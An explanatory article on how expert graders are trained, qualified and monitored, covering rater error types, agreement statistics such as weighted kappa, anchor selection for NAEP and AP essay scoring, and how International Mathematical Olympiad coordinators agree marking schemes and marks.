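# Training, qualifying and calibrating expert graders

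## What graders are being trained to agree on

Examination boards, competitions and professional bodies often have to grade work that can't be marked against an answer key, such as an essay, a proof or a medical student's interview with a patient. They give this work to subject experts, who need to apply the same standard so that a candidate's result doesn't depend on who graded it. Calibration usually means getting graders to that standard and keeping them there. It includes training, the tests graders take before they start and the checks supervisors run afterwards. Testing organisations developed most of these methods for grading work by people. AI developers now hire experts to grade what their models write, so they face the same problem with a kind of response the methods were not designed for.

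Here, a grader is the person who assigns the score. Other terms in the literature are rater, scorer, reader, marker and examiner. A response is the work being scored, whoever or whatever produced it.

### Why two experts give different scores

In *Constructed-Response Scoring*, an introduction for general readers from the American testing organisation ETS, McClellan (2010) treats subject knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for grading. Suppose two historians read the same essay, which makes an original argument but misdates a treaty. Both notice the wrong date, but one would take off a point and the other thinks it hardly matters beside the argument. Their knowledge of history won't settle this, because they disagree about how much the error should count on the grading scale.

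In *Rater effects*, Eckes (2017) says that graders construct an evaluation rather than read a score off a performance. They draw on their professional experience, their expectations of candidates at that level and their own understanding of the words that define each point on the scale, all of which differ from one expert to the next. Eckes traces concern about this to Edgeworth, who wrote in 1890 about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations.

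Training therefore has to teach graders what their expertise doesn't settle, starting with a rubric, the written rules for what earns each score. A simple rubric for a social studies question in ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives two points for two accurate pieces of evidence, one point for one, and zero for none. Rubrics for longer work are looser. In the same document's essay rubric, a 4 is "generally well-developed", while a 3 is "obviously flawed" but competent, and two conscientious graders could easily give the same essay different scores.

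Graders are also trained to match consensus scores, the scores that senior graders have agreed on for particular responses. If three senior graders read an essay, argue about it and settle on 4, a trainee who gives it a 3 has made an error, even if the trainee's reasons are good.

Errors of this kind take several forms. *Severity* is a steady tendency to score below the consensus. A severe grader gives 3s to essays with a consensus score of 4, and 4s to those with a consensus score of 5. The opposite is leniency, and medical educators call severe graders hawks and lenient ones doves. Eckes describes severity as the most pervasive and damaging of these errors. *Central tendency* is overuse of the middle of the scale, as when a grader with six points available gives a 3 or a 4 to nearly every essay, including the very good and the very bad. *Random error* has no pattern. A grader gives an essay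 a 4 today but would have given it a 3 or a 5 yesterday. *Drift* is a change in the standard over time, and it can affect one grader or a whole panel together. A grader might match the consensus in the first week and score half a point high by the third, perhaps because a long run of weak essays has made ordinary ones look good.

Eckes's list also includes halo, where a grader's general impression of a candidate affects the scores on criteria that should be judged separately, and bias, where a grader is harsher on some groups or tasks than on others.

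Different grading faults need different corrections. Telling a severe grader to score a point higher is good advice, but the same advice to a grader with central tendency would correct the scores at the top of the scale and make those at the bottom worse. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, call it a truism that even highly experienced and specially trained graders show some error and bias. They work on statistical models that estimate each grader's severity and adjust the results for it.

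### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Two graders *agree* if they give the same scores, whereas a grader is *accurate* if their scores match the consensus. The two are easy to confuse because a testing programme can measure agreement simply by having two people score the same response, and a high level of agreement looks like proof of quality.

Agreement between graders does not prove that their scores are correct. If two graders both take off a point for bad spelling under a rubric that does not mention spelling, they agree perfectly and are both wrong. McClellan warns about this case, and ETS explains in a footnote that an error made by all graders produces no difference between any two of them, so comparing graders cannot reveal it. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* concludes from this that agreement statistics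 cannot establish how much inaccuracy there is, or of what type.

Agreement is still worth measuring. Low agreement warns of a problem, often with the rubric rather than the graders. McClellan also points out that a random sample of double-scored work includes borderline cases, while the pre-scored responses that programmes use to check accuracy are usually clear examples of their score, because the senior graders had to be sure of them. A grader may therefore look better on the accuracy check than in ordinary work.

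Accuracy also has a limit, because the consensus score it is measured against is itself a judgement. ETS asks for several content experts behind each consensus score, and McClellan for at least two who verify it independently. This guards against one person's eccentricity, but not against a taste that all the senior graders share. If they all favour long essays, they will give longer essays higher consensus scores, and trainees' accuracy figures will improve as they learn the same preference.

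The panel has then agreed on the wrong standard, and its scores lack *validity*, meaning good grounds for the conclusions that people draw from them. McClellan gives the example of an examiner who measures candidates' height very consistently but learns nothing about their writing. Consistent scores are necessary for a sound decision but not sufficient. Evidence of validity has to come from something other than graders' agreement with each other or with the consensus. ETS suggests asking whether the rubric covers the whole skill, whether scores on one task predict scores on similar tasks, and whether they correlate with other indicators of the same ability.

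Testing companies call their pre-scored check responses "validity responses" and report "validity agreement". These terms can mislead, because the agreement figure measures only accuracy, in the sense above.

### The measures

Here $x_i$ is the score a grader gives response $i$, and $c_i$ is that response's consensus score. *Exact agreement* is the share of responses for which $x_i = c_i$. *Agreement within one point* is the share for which $x_i$ and $c_i$ differ by at most one, so it includes exact matches. If there are two graders and no consensus score, the second grader's scores replace $c_i$. Both measures are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on the length of the scale. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a grader who gives every response a 1 without reading it achieves 100% agreement within one point.

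*Mean signed deviation* is the average gap, with its direction kept:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - c_i)$$

A negative value means severity and a positive one leniency. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, describe a related measure, the mean absolute deviation, which ignores the signs and so gives the typical size of a grader's errors but not their direction.

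*Weighted kappa* is less transparent. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of responses to which the grader gave score $i$ and the senior graders score $j$. Let $p_{i+}$ be the share of all responses to which the grader gave $i$, and $p_{+j}$ the share with consensus score $j$. In the form that de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, set out,

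$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, p_{i+}\, p_{+j}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for giving $i$ to a response worth $j$. Testing programmes usually choose $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, which makes a two-point miss four times as bad as a one-point miss; the result is quadratic weighted kappa. The top of the fraction is then the average squared gap between grader and consensus. The bottom is the average squared gap that would result if the grader handed out the same number of each score but dealt them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

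Suppose ten essays on a six-point scale have consensus scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and a grader scores each one exactly one point lower. Exact agreement is 0%, agreement within one point is 100%, and the mean signed deviation is −1. The Pearson correlation is 1, because it measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together in proportion. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the gap expected by chance. The average squared gap is 1. The chance gap is the sum of the two sets' variances and the square of the difference between their means, which is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

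This grader appears useless, flawless, respectable or a point too harsh, depending on which column a supervisor reads. Adding two more graders who scored the same ten essays makes the comparison more informative. One has central tendency and gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. The other is erratic and gives 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 6, 6.

| Grader | Exact agreement | Within one point | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean signed deviation |
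|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Central tendency | 60% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Erratic | 20% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0 |

Agreement within one point does not distinguish the three graders at all, and kappa barely does. The mean deviation identifies the severe grader but shows no problem with the other two. None of the columns would reveal drift. A grader who scores a point high all morning and a point low all afternoon has a mean deviation of zero if the two halves are equal in size, and only separate figures for morning and afternoon would show the change.

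How much a grader's severity matters depends on who else is grading. *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) shows this with invented data in which three judges rate the same ten counsellors. The judges put the counsellors in the same order but never give the same number, because each judge sits two points above the last. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated, is 1.00 if one ignores the judges' different levels and 0.18 if one counts them as error. Ignoring them is reasonable when the same judges rate everybody and only the order counts. But in a large examination, different judges normally rate different people, and the levels should then count as error because a candidate can lose two points by being assigned to a more severe judge.

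Kappa needs some care even as a summary, because its value depends on the penalties, the mix of responses and the length of the scale. De Raadt and colleagues report that many statisticians regard the choice of penalties as arbitrary. The severe grader's kappa is 0.80 when penalties are proportional to the square of the gap, 0.44 when they are proportional to the gap itself, and −0.19 when every miss gets the same penalty. If the ten essays had been five 3s and five 4s, the same grader making the same one-point error would have had a quadratic kappa of 0.33. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) shows algebraically that kappa can rise or fall with the selection of responses for rescoring, even when the grading stays the same. Shorter scales tend to raise exact agreement but lower quadratic kappa.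 ETS therefore declines to name one acceptable threshold for all tests and advises programmes to use several measures together.

### The procedure and its four settings

Senior graders first hold a range-finding meeting, where they read a sample of real responses, set consensus scores and choose anchor responses as examples of each score. Trainees study the rubric and the anchors, then grade a practice set of pre-scored responses and go over the results with a trainer. Next they grade a qualifying set alone. A trainee who falls short will commonly get more training and a second try, but does not grade live work after failing again. Once live grading begins, supervisors mix unmarked, pre-scored responses (seeded responses) into the live work. They also review scores a grader has already given (back-reading) and send some responses to a second grader. When these checks reveal drift or another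 fault, supervisors recalibrate the grader with fresh examples, a short test or a conversation. In bad cases, they cancel the scores and have others regrade the work.

The evidence on how well this works comes mainly from four settings. In state and national essay scoring, paid graders score large numbers of essays on screen. The 2017 writing tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of school achievement, involved 95,412 responses, 112 graders and 11 team leaders, according to NCES, the federal statistics agency in charge of the survey. At the Advanced Placement (AP) readings, school and university teachers meet each year to score the written answers of American secondary-school students who have taken university-level courses. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a proof-writing contest for secondary-school students, uses coordination,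 in which the host country's coordinators meet a team's own leaders to agree the mark for each solution. In clinical examinations, examiners watch medical students or doctors deal with patients, or with actors playing them, and usually have to score on the spot, with no script to go back to.

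## Choosing the anchor responses

Graders learn what a 4 looks like mainly from the anchor responses, which each come with a consensus score and a written explanation. Senior graders choose these responses at a range-finding meeting, where they often fix problems in the rubric too. The responses later used to test graders come from the same meeting, so a mistake there affects both the training and the checks on it.

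### Finding enough responses

Range-finding requires real responses, so students have to take the test before grader training can begin. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tries out each new question on a national sample of students and collects about 500 responses to it, according to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*. The specialists who choose the examples get 200 responses per question, according to NCES's account of scoring schedules.

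ETS advises programmes to have as many responses as possible available, because the examples have to cover more than the points on the scale. They should include essays that vary in length, vocabulary and sentence structure, speech in different accents and at different speeds, and different approaches to the same task. ETS also wants the examples to reflect the native languages and cultural backgrounds of test takers, especially where a recording reveals something about the speaker.

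The main reason to collect a large pool of responses is that some scores are rare. If one student in a hundred earns the top score, a random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no top response. With 200 responses the chance is 13%, and with 500 it is under 1%. Panels usually need more than one example, however. The writing specifications of the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, call for low, middle and high examples at every score. A random sample of 200 would contain fewer than three top responses about two times in three, and a sample of 500 about one time in eight. Panels therefore have to search for responses at the ends of the scale, and ETS asks them to document how they searched.

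### Agreeing on a score

For NAEP, a standing committee of teachers, subject specialists and curriculum experts checks the rubric against the first student responses and oversees the choice of examples. In Oregon, experienced scoring directors have met twice a year, for three days each time, to prepare training papers and settle the papers' official scores, according to the Oregon Department of Education's *The Essential Skill of Writing*. ETS wants the senior graders on a panel to have a consistent record of accurate scoring, and it asks programmes to document the members' names and qualifications.

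Panel members should score each response separately before they discuss it. If the most senior person speaks first, the others may go along, and the consensus will reflect only one person's opinion. Once everyone has written down a score, they compare scores and argue from the wording of the rubric.

A consensus score is one the members agree on, not an average of their scores. If three members give an essay a 3 and three give it a 5, the average is 4, which none of them thinks is right and nobody could explain to a trainee. ETS asks for a "true consensus" and warns that an example without a definite score may lead to errors in live grading.

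A response that still divides the panel after discussion shouldn't become an anchor or a test response. One such response may just be odd, but several that divide the panel in the same way suggest a gap in the rubric. For example, if members keep disagreeing about responses that argue well but get one date wrong, the rubric probably doesn't specify how much a factual error should lower the score. The panel then has to write a rule and review the responses it has already scored, because those scores followed the old wording.

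Some rubrics are drawn from the responses themselves. In the Governing Board's suggested process for writing tests, experts and teachers read a wide sample of trial papers, sort them into piles by quality and describe what distinguishes each pile. They treat the rubric as a draft until the trial results are in. Even the number of points on the scale can change at this stage. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) gives the example of a task that asks test takers to combine information into one sentence. Three points look like enough when the designers write the task, but the trial responses vary so much that the designers add a fourth.

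NAEP allows such changes only until a question first enters the live survey (or, in reading and mathematics, a larger trial a year earlier). It then fixes the rubric and training materials, because it will compare scores on that question from year to year. After that, staff rarely change the rubric. When students produce a new type of response, staff add a note on how graders applied the existing rules to it. Olympiad coordinators, by contrast, agree a marking scheme before they have any contestants' answers to read.

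### Reading samples before an AP exam

AP leaders choose their samples shortly before the main grading begins. A teacher in charge of one essay question on the 2009 English Literature exam described the work in the Washington Examiner's *An inside look at Advanced Placement test grading* (2009). Ten teachers met before about 1,000 graders arrived to score nearly a million essays. The nine-point rubric stayed the same from year to year, so the leaders looked for essays that showed what adjectives such as "persuasive" and "sophisticated" meant. Otherwise, each grader would have interpreted those words by the standards of their own classroom.

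On the first morning, three teachers and a former teacher who worked for ETS read essays from an initial group of 100 exam booklets and attached sticky notes with their opinions and scores. They passed the essays to one another for second and third opinions. When they agreed on an essay, they put it in one of nine piles, one for each score. On the second day they reread the piles and wrote fuller notes.

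They wanted five to ten samples for each score, or 45 to 90 essays for one question. A hundred booklets could supply ten at every score only if the scores were spread almost evenly. They seldom are, so the highest and lowest piles would usually be the hardest to fill. If the second reader can see the first reader's score on the sticky note, the second opinion is not independent. Rereading the piles the next day lets the panel change its mind, but by then everyone knows what the others think.

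The leaders then had to persuade 120 table leaders, who would each supervise eight graders, that the samples deserved their scores. This was a useful test, since a table leader who couldn't follow the reasoning would have trouble teaching it.

In psychology, leaders rely more on the samples to decide what counts as a correct answer. Alan Feldman, a table leader since 2004, told The Glen Echo in 2026 that leaders arrive a few days early and read a few hundred sample answers. They look for unexpected correct answers and for questions that many students misread, and they decide what earns credit. The scores they give in these sessions don't count for the students. The College Board's *AP Reading 2025 Is Under Way* (2025) confirms that leaders in each subject select and agree on the benchmark samples and scoring guidelines. Graders were due to apply them to about 25 million responses that year,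 so one poorly chosen sample could affect many students.

### Clear, borderline and atypical examples

A panel has to decide whether to show graders typical examples of each score or examples from its edges. Baldwin and colleagues call clear examples "benchmarks" and responses that cover the range within each score "rangefinders". Trainees normally see benchmarks with the scores attached and practice on rangefinders with the scores hidden.

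Clear examples are easier to learn from than borderline ones. A trainee who reads a solid 4 and a solid 5 can see what separates them, and the senior graders can defend both scores with confidence. But these examples don't show exactly where a 4 ends and a 5 begins, so graders will draw the line in different places when an essay falls between the two. A high 4 and a low 5, read together, show trainees where the panel drew it.

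Panels find borderline anchors the hardest to agree on, and a trainee who starts with them may conclude that the scores barely differ. They are worth using only if the panel has firmly agreed which score each one should get and can say why. It makes sense to teach typical responses for each score before borderline ones. NAEP does something similar in its practice sets. According to NCES, the first set usually contains more straightforward papers and the second more challenging ones.

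The Governing Board goes further than Baldwin and colleagues by asking for low and high examples of every score in the rubric's own illustrations, not just in practice material. On a six-point scale, that means at least 18 responses, and more to cover differences in style. This suits long essays, where quality varies a good deal within a score, but a "high 1" may not mean much on a question that awards two points for two facts.

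Graders will also meet responses that the rubric's author did not anticipate. ETS advises programmes to include examples of such responses, both off-topic and unscorable, and to teach graders when to score them and when to pass them to a more expert colleague. Baldwin and colleagues add to the list blank answers, answers in another language, upsetting material and unforeseen approaches that may be valid.

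Valid but unexpected approaches are the hardest atypical responses to handle fairly. A blank page needs only a rule, but a correct answer reached by an unusual method requires a judgement about what the task was meant to measure. If the panel doesn't make that judgement, hundreds of graders will make it separately. ETS asks programmes to document how they looked for atypical responses, since a modest random sample will contain few of them.

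### What an annotation should explain

Graders learn the panel's decision from an anchor's score and the reasons for it from the annotation. According to *Constructed Response Scoring Training* (2023), a set of slides for a social studies test, an annotation should explain how the response meets the criteria for its score, use the language of the rubric and concentrate on the response's strengths or weaknesses. It should be in plain language and the present tense, and it may quote the student.

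The slides use a two-point question about mercantilism, the economic policy under which Britain restricted its colonies' trade. Students had to define the policy and explain how it helped cause the American Revolution. Two anchors have a score of 1. In one, the student fails to define mercantilism but mentions that colonists boycotted taxed imports. In the other, the student defines the policy adequately but never connects it to the Revolution. A trainee who sees both learns that either half of the answer can earn the point, which two anchors of the same type would not have shown.

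Two annotations in the slides also explain too little. One anchor earns 2 points, and its annotation accepts "territory is only allowed to trade with their mother-country" as a correct definition. A practice response describes a strong government that takes control of a place and "forces it to only trade with them". It earns 1 point because its annotation counts the restricted trade as a cause of the Revolution but says the student fails to define the policy. There may be a good reason for treating the two phrases differently, but neither annotation gives it, so trainees have no rule to apply to similar answers.

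A useful annotation identifies the rubric wording that applies and the part of the response that meets or fails it. For a borderline response, the annotation should also give the reason the response didn't receive the neighbouring score. "This is a 3 because it demonstrates competence" is not much help to a trainee who wants to know why the response isn't a 4.

Panels need to get the anchors' official scores right before training starts, because trainees may have little chance to correct them later. Oregon's instructions tell trainers to explain each official score in the language of the scoring guide and to avoid arguments about whether the score is valid. That keeps a session on schedule, but a wrong score will probably go uncorrected.

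### Dividing the responses into sets

Once the panel has agreed on enough scores, it divides the responses among four uses.

| Set | When graders learn the scores | What the panel should put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | At once, with annotations | Clear examples of every score, then examples near the boundaries |
| Practice | After scoring, in discussion or feedback | Harder and borderline cases, and unusual ways of answering correctly |
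| Qualifying | Only after finishing the set | The range of scores and common types of response, all within what training has covered |
| Seeded | Only afterwards, if a supervisor gives feedback | Responses that look like ordinary live work and have definite scores |

NCES's *Training Packets* (2008) lists what each NAEP grader receives: the question and any reading passage, the rubric, the anchors, the practice sets and the qualifying sets. A question usually has one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers. According to NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), NAEP adds two qualifying sets of the same size for complex questions, and in some subjects these include high and low examples of the same score. The practice and qualifying sets for a complex question therefore use 30 to 48 responses, not counting anchors or seeded responses. Eighteen anchors for a six-point scale would bring the total to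 between 48 and 66.

The panel should first sort the agreed responses by score and type, then divide them so that each set gets a fair mixture. If the panel picks all its anchors first, it may use up the only good examples of a 6 and have none left to test whether graders can recognise one. The two qualifying sets also need to be about equally hard, or a trainee who fails the first may pass the second just because it is easier. The papers in each NAEP set are in random order so that graders can't guess a paper's score from its position.

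No response should appear in more than one set. A qualifying set should show whether a trainee can apply the standard to new work. If a trainer has already discussed one of its essays, the trainee may remember the score. Suppose a set of ten contains two essays from practice, and a trainee remembers both and scores six of the other eight correctly. The trainee gets 80% on the set but was only 75% accurate on new work, and even that small a difference can decide whether someone passes.

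A grader who recognises a seeded response knows that it is a check and may grade it more carefully than the live work around it. Graders can also come to recognise a seeded response if it recurs during a long run, so a programme needs more seeded responses the longer graders work.

NAEP makes an exception for recalibration, where staff may reuse papers from the training sets. Reusing them is reasonable if the aim is to remind graders of the standard, but it makes for a weaker test, because a good result might only mean that graders remember the papers.

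### One rubric with two sets of anchors

*Operationalizing the Rubric* (Popp, Ryan and Thompson, 2003) tested whether the choice of anchors affects scores. If anchors merely illustrated a rubric, any competent selection should lead to similar scores. The graders all used the same rubric to score writing by 317 third-grade, 180 fifth-grade and 172 eighth-grade American students, aged about 8 to 14. In one condition, the anchors came from the same grade as the writing being scored. In the other, they came from across the three grades. Twelve graders from a commercial testing company used the mixed anchors, and six or seven scored each grade with its own anchors.

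The researchers analysed the scores with many-facet Rasch models, which estimate the quality of each piece of writing and the severity of each grader together. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = B_n - C_j - F_k$$

Here $P_{njk}$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives piece $n$ a score of $k$, $B_n$ is the quality of the piece, $C_j$ is the severity of the grader, and $F_k$ is the difficulty of moving from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. Writing and graders are two "facets", and models with three or four facets add similar terms.

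*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) describes an experiment in which writing scores differed in size and rank order depending on which anchors the graders had used. The researchers presumed that the anchors caused this, rather than a difference in overall severity between the groups of graders.

The change in rank order is the more troubling result. If mixed anchors only took a point off every essay, the testing company could add it back. In the equation, a more severe grader has a larger $C_j$, which lowers the expected score of every piece but leaves the pieces in the same order. A change in order means that some students gained relative to others, and adding the same number of points to every score would not undo that.

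Suppose the best third-grade anchors stand out for lively detail, while the best eighth-grade anchors stand out for organisation. A third-grader whose writing is vivid but disorganised would do well compared with the first group and badly compared with the second. A well-organised but dull writer might do the reverse. The rubric would be the same, but graders would have learned to weight its criteria differently.

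Different people graded in the two conditions, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the anchors. Any two groups of graders will rank essays somewhat differently because of random error and personal taste. The experiment also compared two very different policies for choosing anchors, so it doesn't estimate how far scores would move if two careful panels chose from the same pool of third-grade essays. The 2009 article lists the reliability of anchor selection among the questions nobody had investigated. Still, the finding fits what graders do. A phrase such as "well-developed" has no fixed meaning until somebody points to an essay, so Popp and colleagues call the anchors the operational definition of the rubric.

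A testing programme can therefore change its standard by changing its anchors, even if the rubric stays the same. Agreement statistics may not reveal the change, just as they may not reveal other errors that all graders share. A programme that replaces its anchors from one year to the next needs to show that graders would still give old responses the same scores as before. NAEP does this by keeping its training materials for the life of a question and having graders score responses from earlier years alongside the new ones.

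Both policies in the experiment are defensible. The Governing Board recommends anchors specific to the grade and the task, partly so that a fourth-grader can earn a 6. A 6 then means excellent work for a fourth-grader, and a student who scores 4 in both an earlier and a later grade may have improved a great deal. Anchors from several grades measure that improvement better, but younger students may then rarely reach the higher scores. The programme should state which kind of anchors it chose, because readers can't tell from the rubric.

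### How a selection goes wrong

A panel can choose poor anchors if its pool of responses is too narrow. Baldwin and colleagues point out that people who take a trial version are less motivated than people whose results count. The best trial essay may then be well below the best live essay, and a panel that uses it as the anchor for a 6 sets the top of the scale too low. To keep questions secret, programmes also sometimes try them out on a substitute group, such as first-year college students in place of students finishing high school. Differences in background can make that sample less useful. The usual sign of a narrow pool is that graders raise many queries during live grading about responses that resemble none of the anchors. Anchors from human work raise the same concern when graders use them to score answers written by AI.

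Panels in a hurry are tempted to keep only the responses that everyone scored alike. These make training run smoothly, but they are often the easy ones. If a panel sets aside 40 of 200 responses because it couldn't agree on them, about a fifth of the live work may be harder than anything in the training materials. That worsens the problem McClellan describes, in which graders look better on the accuracy check than in ordinary work. To detect it, supervisors can compare accuracy on the pre-scored responses with agreement on a random sample of live work graded by two people. A large gap suggests that the chosen responses were too easy. The panel should also report how many responses it set aside, as a rough measure of how difficult the real work is.

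Anchors can also be too similar in style. Baldwin and colleagues advise against rubrics that require a certain number of examples or a set structure when the task doesn't, because these reward format instead of good thinking. Anchors can have the same effect. If every anchor with a score of 5 is a conventional five-paragraph essay, graders may mark down an equally good essay that takes another form. Similarly, if each anchor is longer than the one scored below it, graders may mark down good responses that are short. A programme can test for style bias by seeding responses that have the same consensus scores but different styles. If a grader's mean signed deviation is zero on the conventional essays and −0.6 on the others, the grader prefers the conventional form, quite possibly because of the anchors.

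Some panels find no example of the top score. The Governing Board reports that NAEP's six-point writing scale often shrank to four or five points because very few papers received the highest scores. Graders who have never seen a 6 are likely to reserve it for a perfect essay and so never give it. A single brilliant anchor may not help much, since other strong essays look like 5s beside it. The Board advises defining a 6 as a paper that may contain minor flaws, and choosing anchors that include the lowest range of the 6s. If a panel still can't find several varied examples at every score, the Board says the programme should consider revising or dropping the task.

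## How olympiad coordinators agree a marking scheme before seeing any answers

The International Mathematical Olympiad can't hold a range-finding meeting, because it has no answers to read until the contest begins. Its *Regulations* call for problems that no other competition has used, and everyone who has seen them must keep them secret until the contest is over, so nobody can try them out on students. The host country's coordinators have to predict what contestants will write and decide in advance how many points to give each kind of partial progress.

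Coordinators have little time to agree a marking scheme. In 2026 they were due in Shanghai on 12 July, three days before the first exam. The contest has six problems, three on each of two days, and contestants get four and a half hours a day. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. The national team leaders form the jury, which chooses the problems and approves the marking schemes before the contest. Leaders later argue for their own students' marks, so it helps that they have to accept the rules before they know which ones would favour those students.

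### Predicting the solutions

Evan Chen, who coordinated in 2024 and 2025, describes the work in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Each problem has its own team of coordinators, who first try to solve it themselves, then meet to discuss the possible solutions and decide which partial results deserve points.

In 2024 Chen's team coordinated Problem 5, in which a snail named Turbo tries to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. When Turbo hits a monster he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

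The answer is three. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If it isn't at the end of the row, he can pass it on the left or the right, step down and move in underneath it. The third row has only one monster, which can block only one of those routes. No column has two monsters, so the cells below the first are all free, and at least one of Turbo's two remaining attempts will succeed. If the first monster is at the end of the row, Turbo can pass it on only one side. He then needs a more careful route, chosen so that if he meets a second monster, he can still reach the free cells below the first.

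The marking scheme had items lettered A to K, but only two mattered for almost every script. Item G gave one point for the idea behind the easier case, a monster that Turbo can pass on both sides. Item H gave one point for the idea behind the harder case, a pair of monsters that lets him cut behind the upper one. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. The coordinators could be confident in these items because they had worked out a more or less complete classification of the strategies that need only three attempts, so they knew before the exam that a correct solution had to fit a fairly narrow pattern.

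Graders without the scheme could easily have scored the same scripts differently. The easier case covers 2,021 of the 2,023 places where the first monster can be, and a mathematician might reasonably give three or four points to a student who solved it. The coordinators gave one point, presumably because most of the difficulty lies in the other two places.

Writing the first draft, with Chen's help, took nearly a whole day. The coordinators understood items G and H after discussing them all day, but the leaders would have only the document, so the team settled on long, clumsy but mathematically airtight wording and added an appendix of figures. Chen then spent several meetings explaining the two items to leaders, using the same figures each time. The figures served some of the same purposes as anchor responses in essay grading.

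### What the coordinators failed to predict

The 2025 problem that Chen helped to grade was about "bonza" functions. A function $f$ from the positive integers to the positive integers is bonza if, for all positive integers $a$ and $b$,

$$f(a) \text{ divides } b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$$

Contestants had to find the smallest number $c$ such that $f(n) \le cn$ for every bonza function $f$ and every $n$. The answer is 4. A complete solution needs a proof that $f(n)$ never exceeds $4n$ and an example where it equals $4n$. Almost all correct solutions reached the same clear milestones, and Chen thinks the team gave these reasonable weights.

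Even so, the coordinators spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that Chen doesn't think any contestant made, and they failed to plan for three situations that came up. One was a proof that $f(p) = 1$ for large primes $p$ which relied on an unproved assumption. Another was a value of $c$ that was too low because of a small, fixable slip in counting factors of 2. The third was an example that worked except that it had $f(2) = 8$.

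The last error is easy to spot, since putting $a = b = 2$ into the definition shows that $f(2)$ must divide 4. It is harder to decide how many points to deduct. The student has found the right kind of example, and changing one value would repair it. But the function as written isn't bonza, so strictly it proves nothing about $c$. Two good mathematicians could disagree by several points.

A sample of real scripts might well have revealed these cases, as the early reading of student answers does for AP leaders. More mathematical analysis probably wouldn't have, because a classification of correct solutions limits what a perfect script can look like but not the ways students can go wrong. The snail problem was easy to grade partly because most contestants who failed to solve it earned either nothing or the single point for item G.

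Coordinators who find a gap in the marking scheme after the exam can't write a new rule, because under the regulations they and the leaders must assess solutions by the schemes the jury approved. They have to agree on how the existing items apply to the unexpected case, then treat it the same way for every country.

### Agreeing each mark with the leaders

Scripts from the second exam reach the coordinators that afternoon, and the meetings start the next morning. In 2024 Chen read scripts from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. In 2025 Chen's table had around 100 scripts, from about 17 full teams. Monash University's *Monash mathematicians lead the world at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* reports 635 contestants that year. Each problem would therefore have needed about six such tables, and all of them would have had to apply the scheme in the same way.

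Contestants write in their own languages, but this mattered less than Chen had expected for the snail problem, because the drawings often showed what a student meant. The 2025 scripts had plenty of equations but were harder to follow, because a coordinator had to know whether a student was claiming something for some prime, all sufficiently large primes or every odd prime. Bad handwriting was often a bigger obstacle than the language.

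Meanwhile, each team's leader and deputy leader grade their own students' scripts independently. Two coordinators then meet them to agree on a mark for each student. The leaders translate where necessary and make the best honest case for the work, while the coordinators try to apply the same standard to everyone. Chen says people jokingly call this an "organized fight" between defence attorneys and prosecutors, though it's much friendlier in practice. When the two sides agree, they sign the marks.

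If the coordinators and the leader can't agree, they take the script to the problem captain, who leads the coordinators for that problem. If they still can't agree, they go to the chief coordinator, who is responsible for all six problems. If the leader still objects, the chief coordinator reports the dispute to the jury and recommends a score, and the jury decides. Few disputes get that far. In 2024, according to Imre Leader, who had briefed the coordinators, nobody had to consider going to the jury. In 2025 Chen called the problem captain over several times, but only to assure a leader that the scheme really was that strict.

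The host country's organisers provide the coordinators, so for the host's own students, the leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed the problem take the coordinators' place. The problem captain helps them.

These meetings give each script an advocate, which almost no other kind of grading does. If an essay grader overlooks a good argument, the mistake usually stands unless the essay is in the sample that a second person checks. A leader who has studied a messy proof, and who can read the student's language, can point to the line that completes the argument. All of the roughly 3,800 marks awarded in 2025 should have gone through such a meeting. A coordinator may see a hundred solutions to a problem, while a leader sees at most six from their own students, so the coordinator can tell whether an idea that looks exceptional to the leader is in fact common.

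Advocacy may also bias the marks. Leaders have good reason to contest a mark that is too low but little reason to contest one that is too high, so the errors left after a meeting are more likely to be lenient. A persistent leader may win a point that a shyer one wouldn't ask for. When coordinators can't read the language of a script, they also depend on a translation from someone who wants the student to do well. The regulations are meant to limit this bias by making leaders responsible for scores that are fair and consistent with the scheme, and coordinators can defend a mark based on their own reading. The IMO could measure the effect of advocacy by recording the marks each side brings to the meeting and comparing them with the marks they sign.

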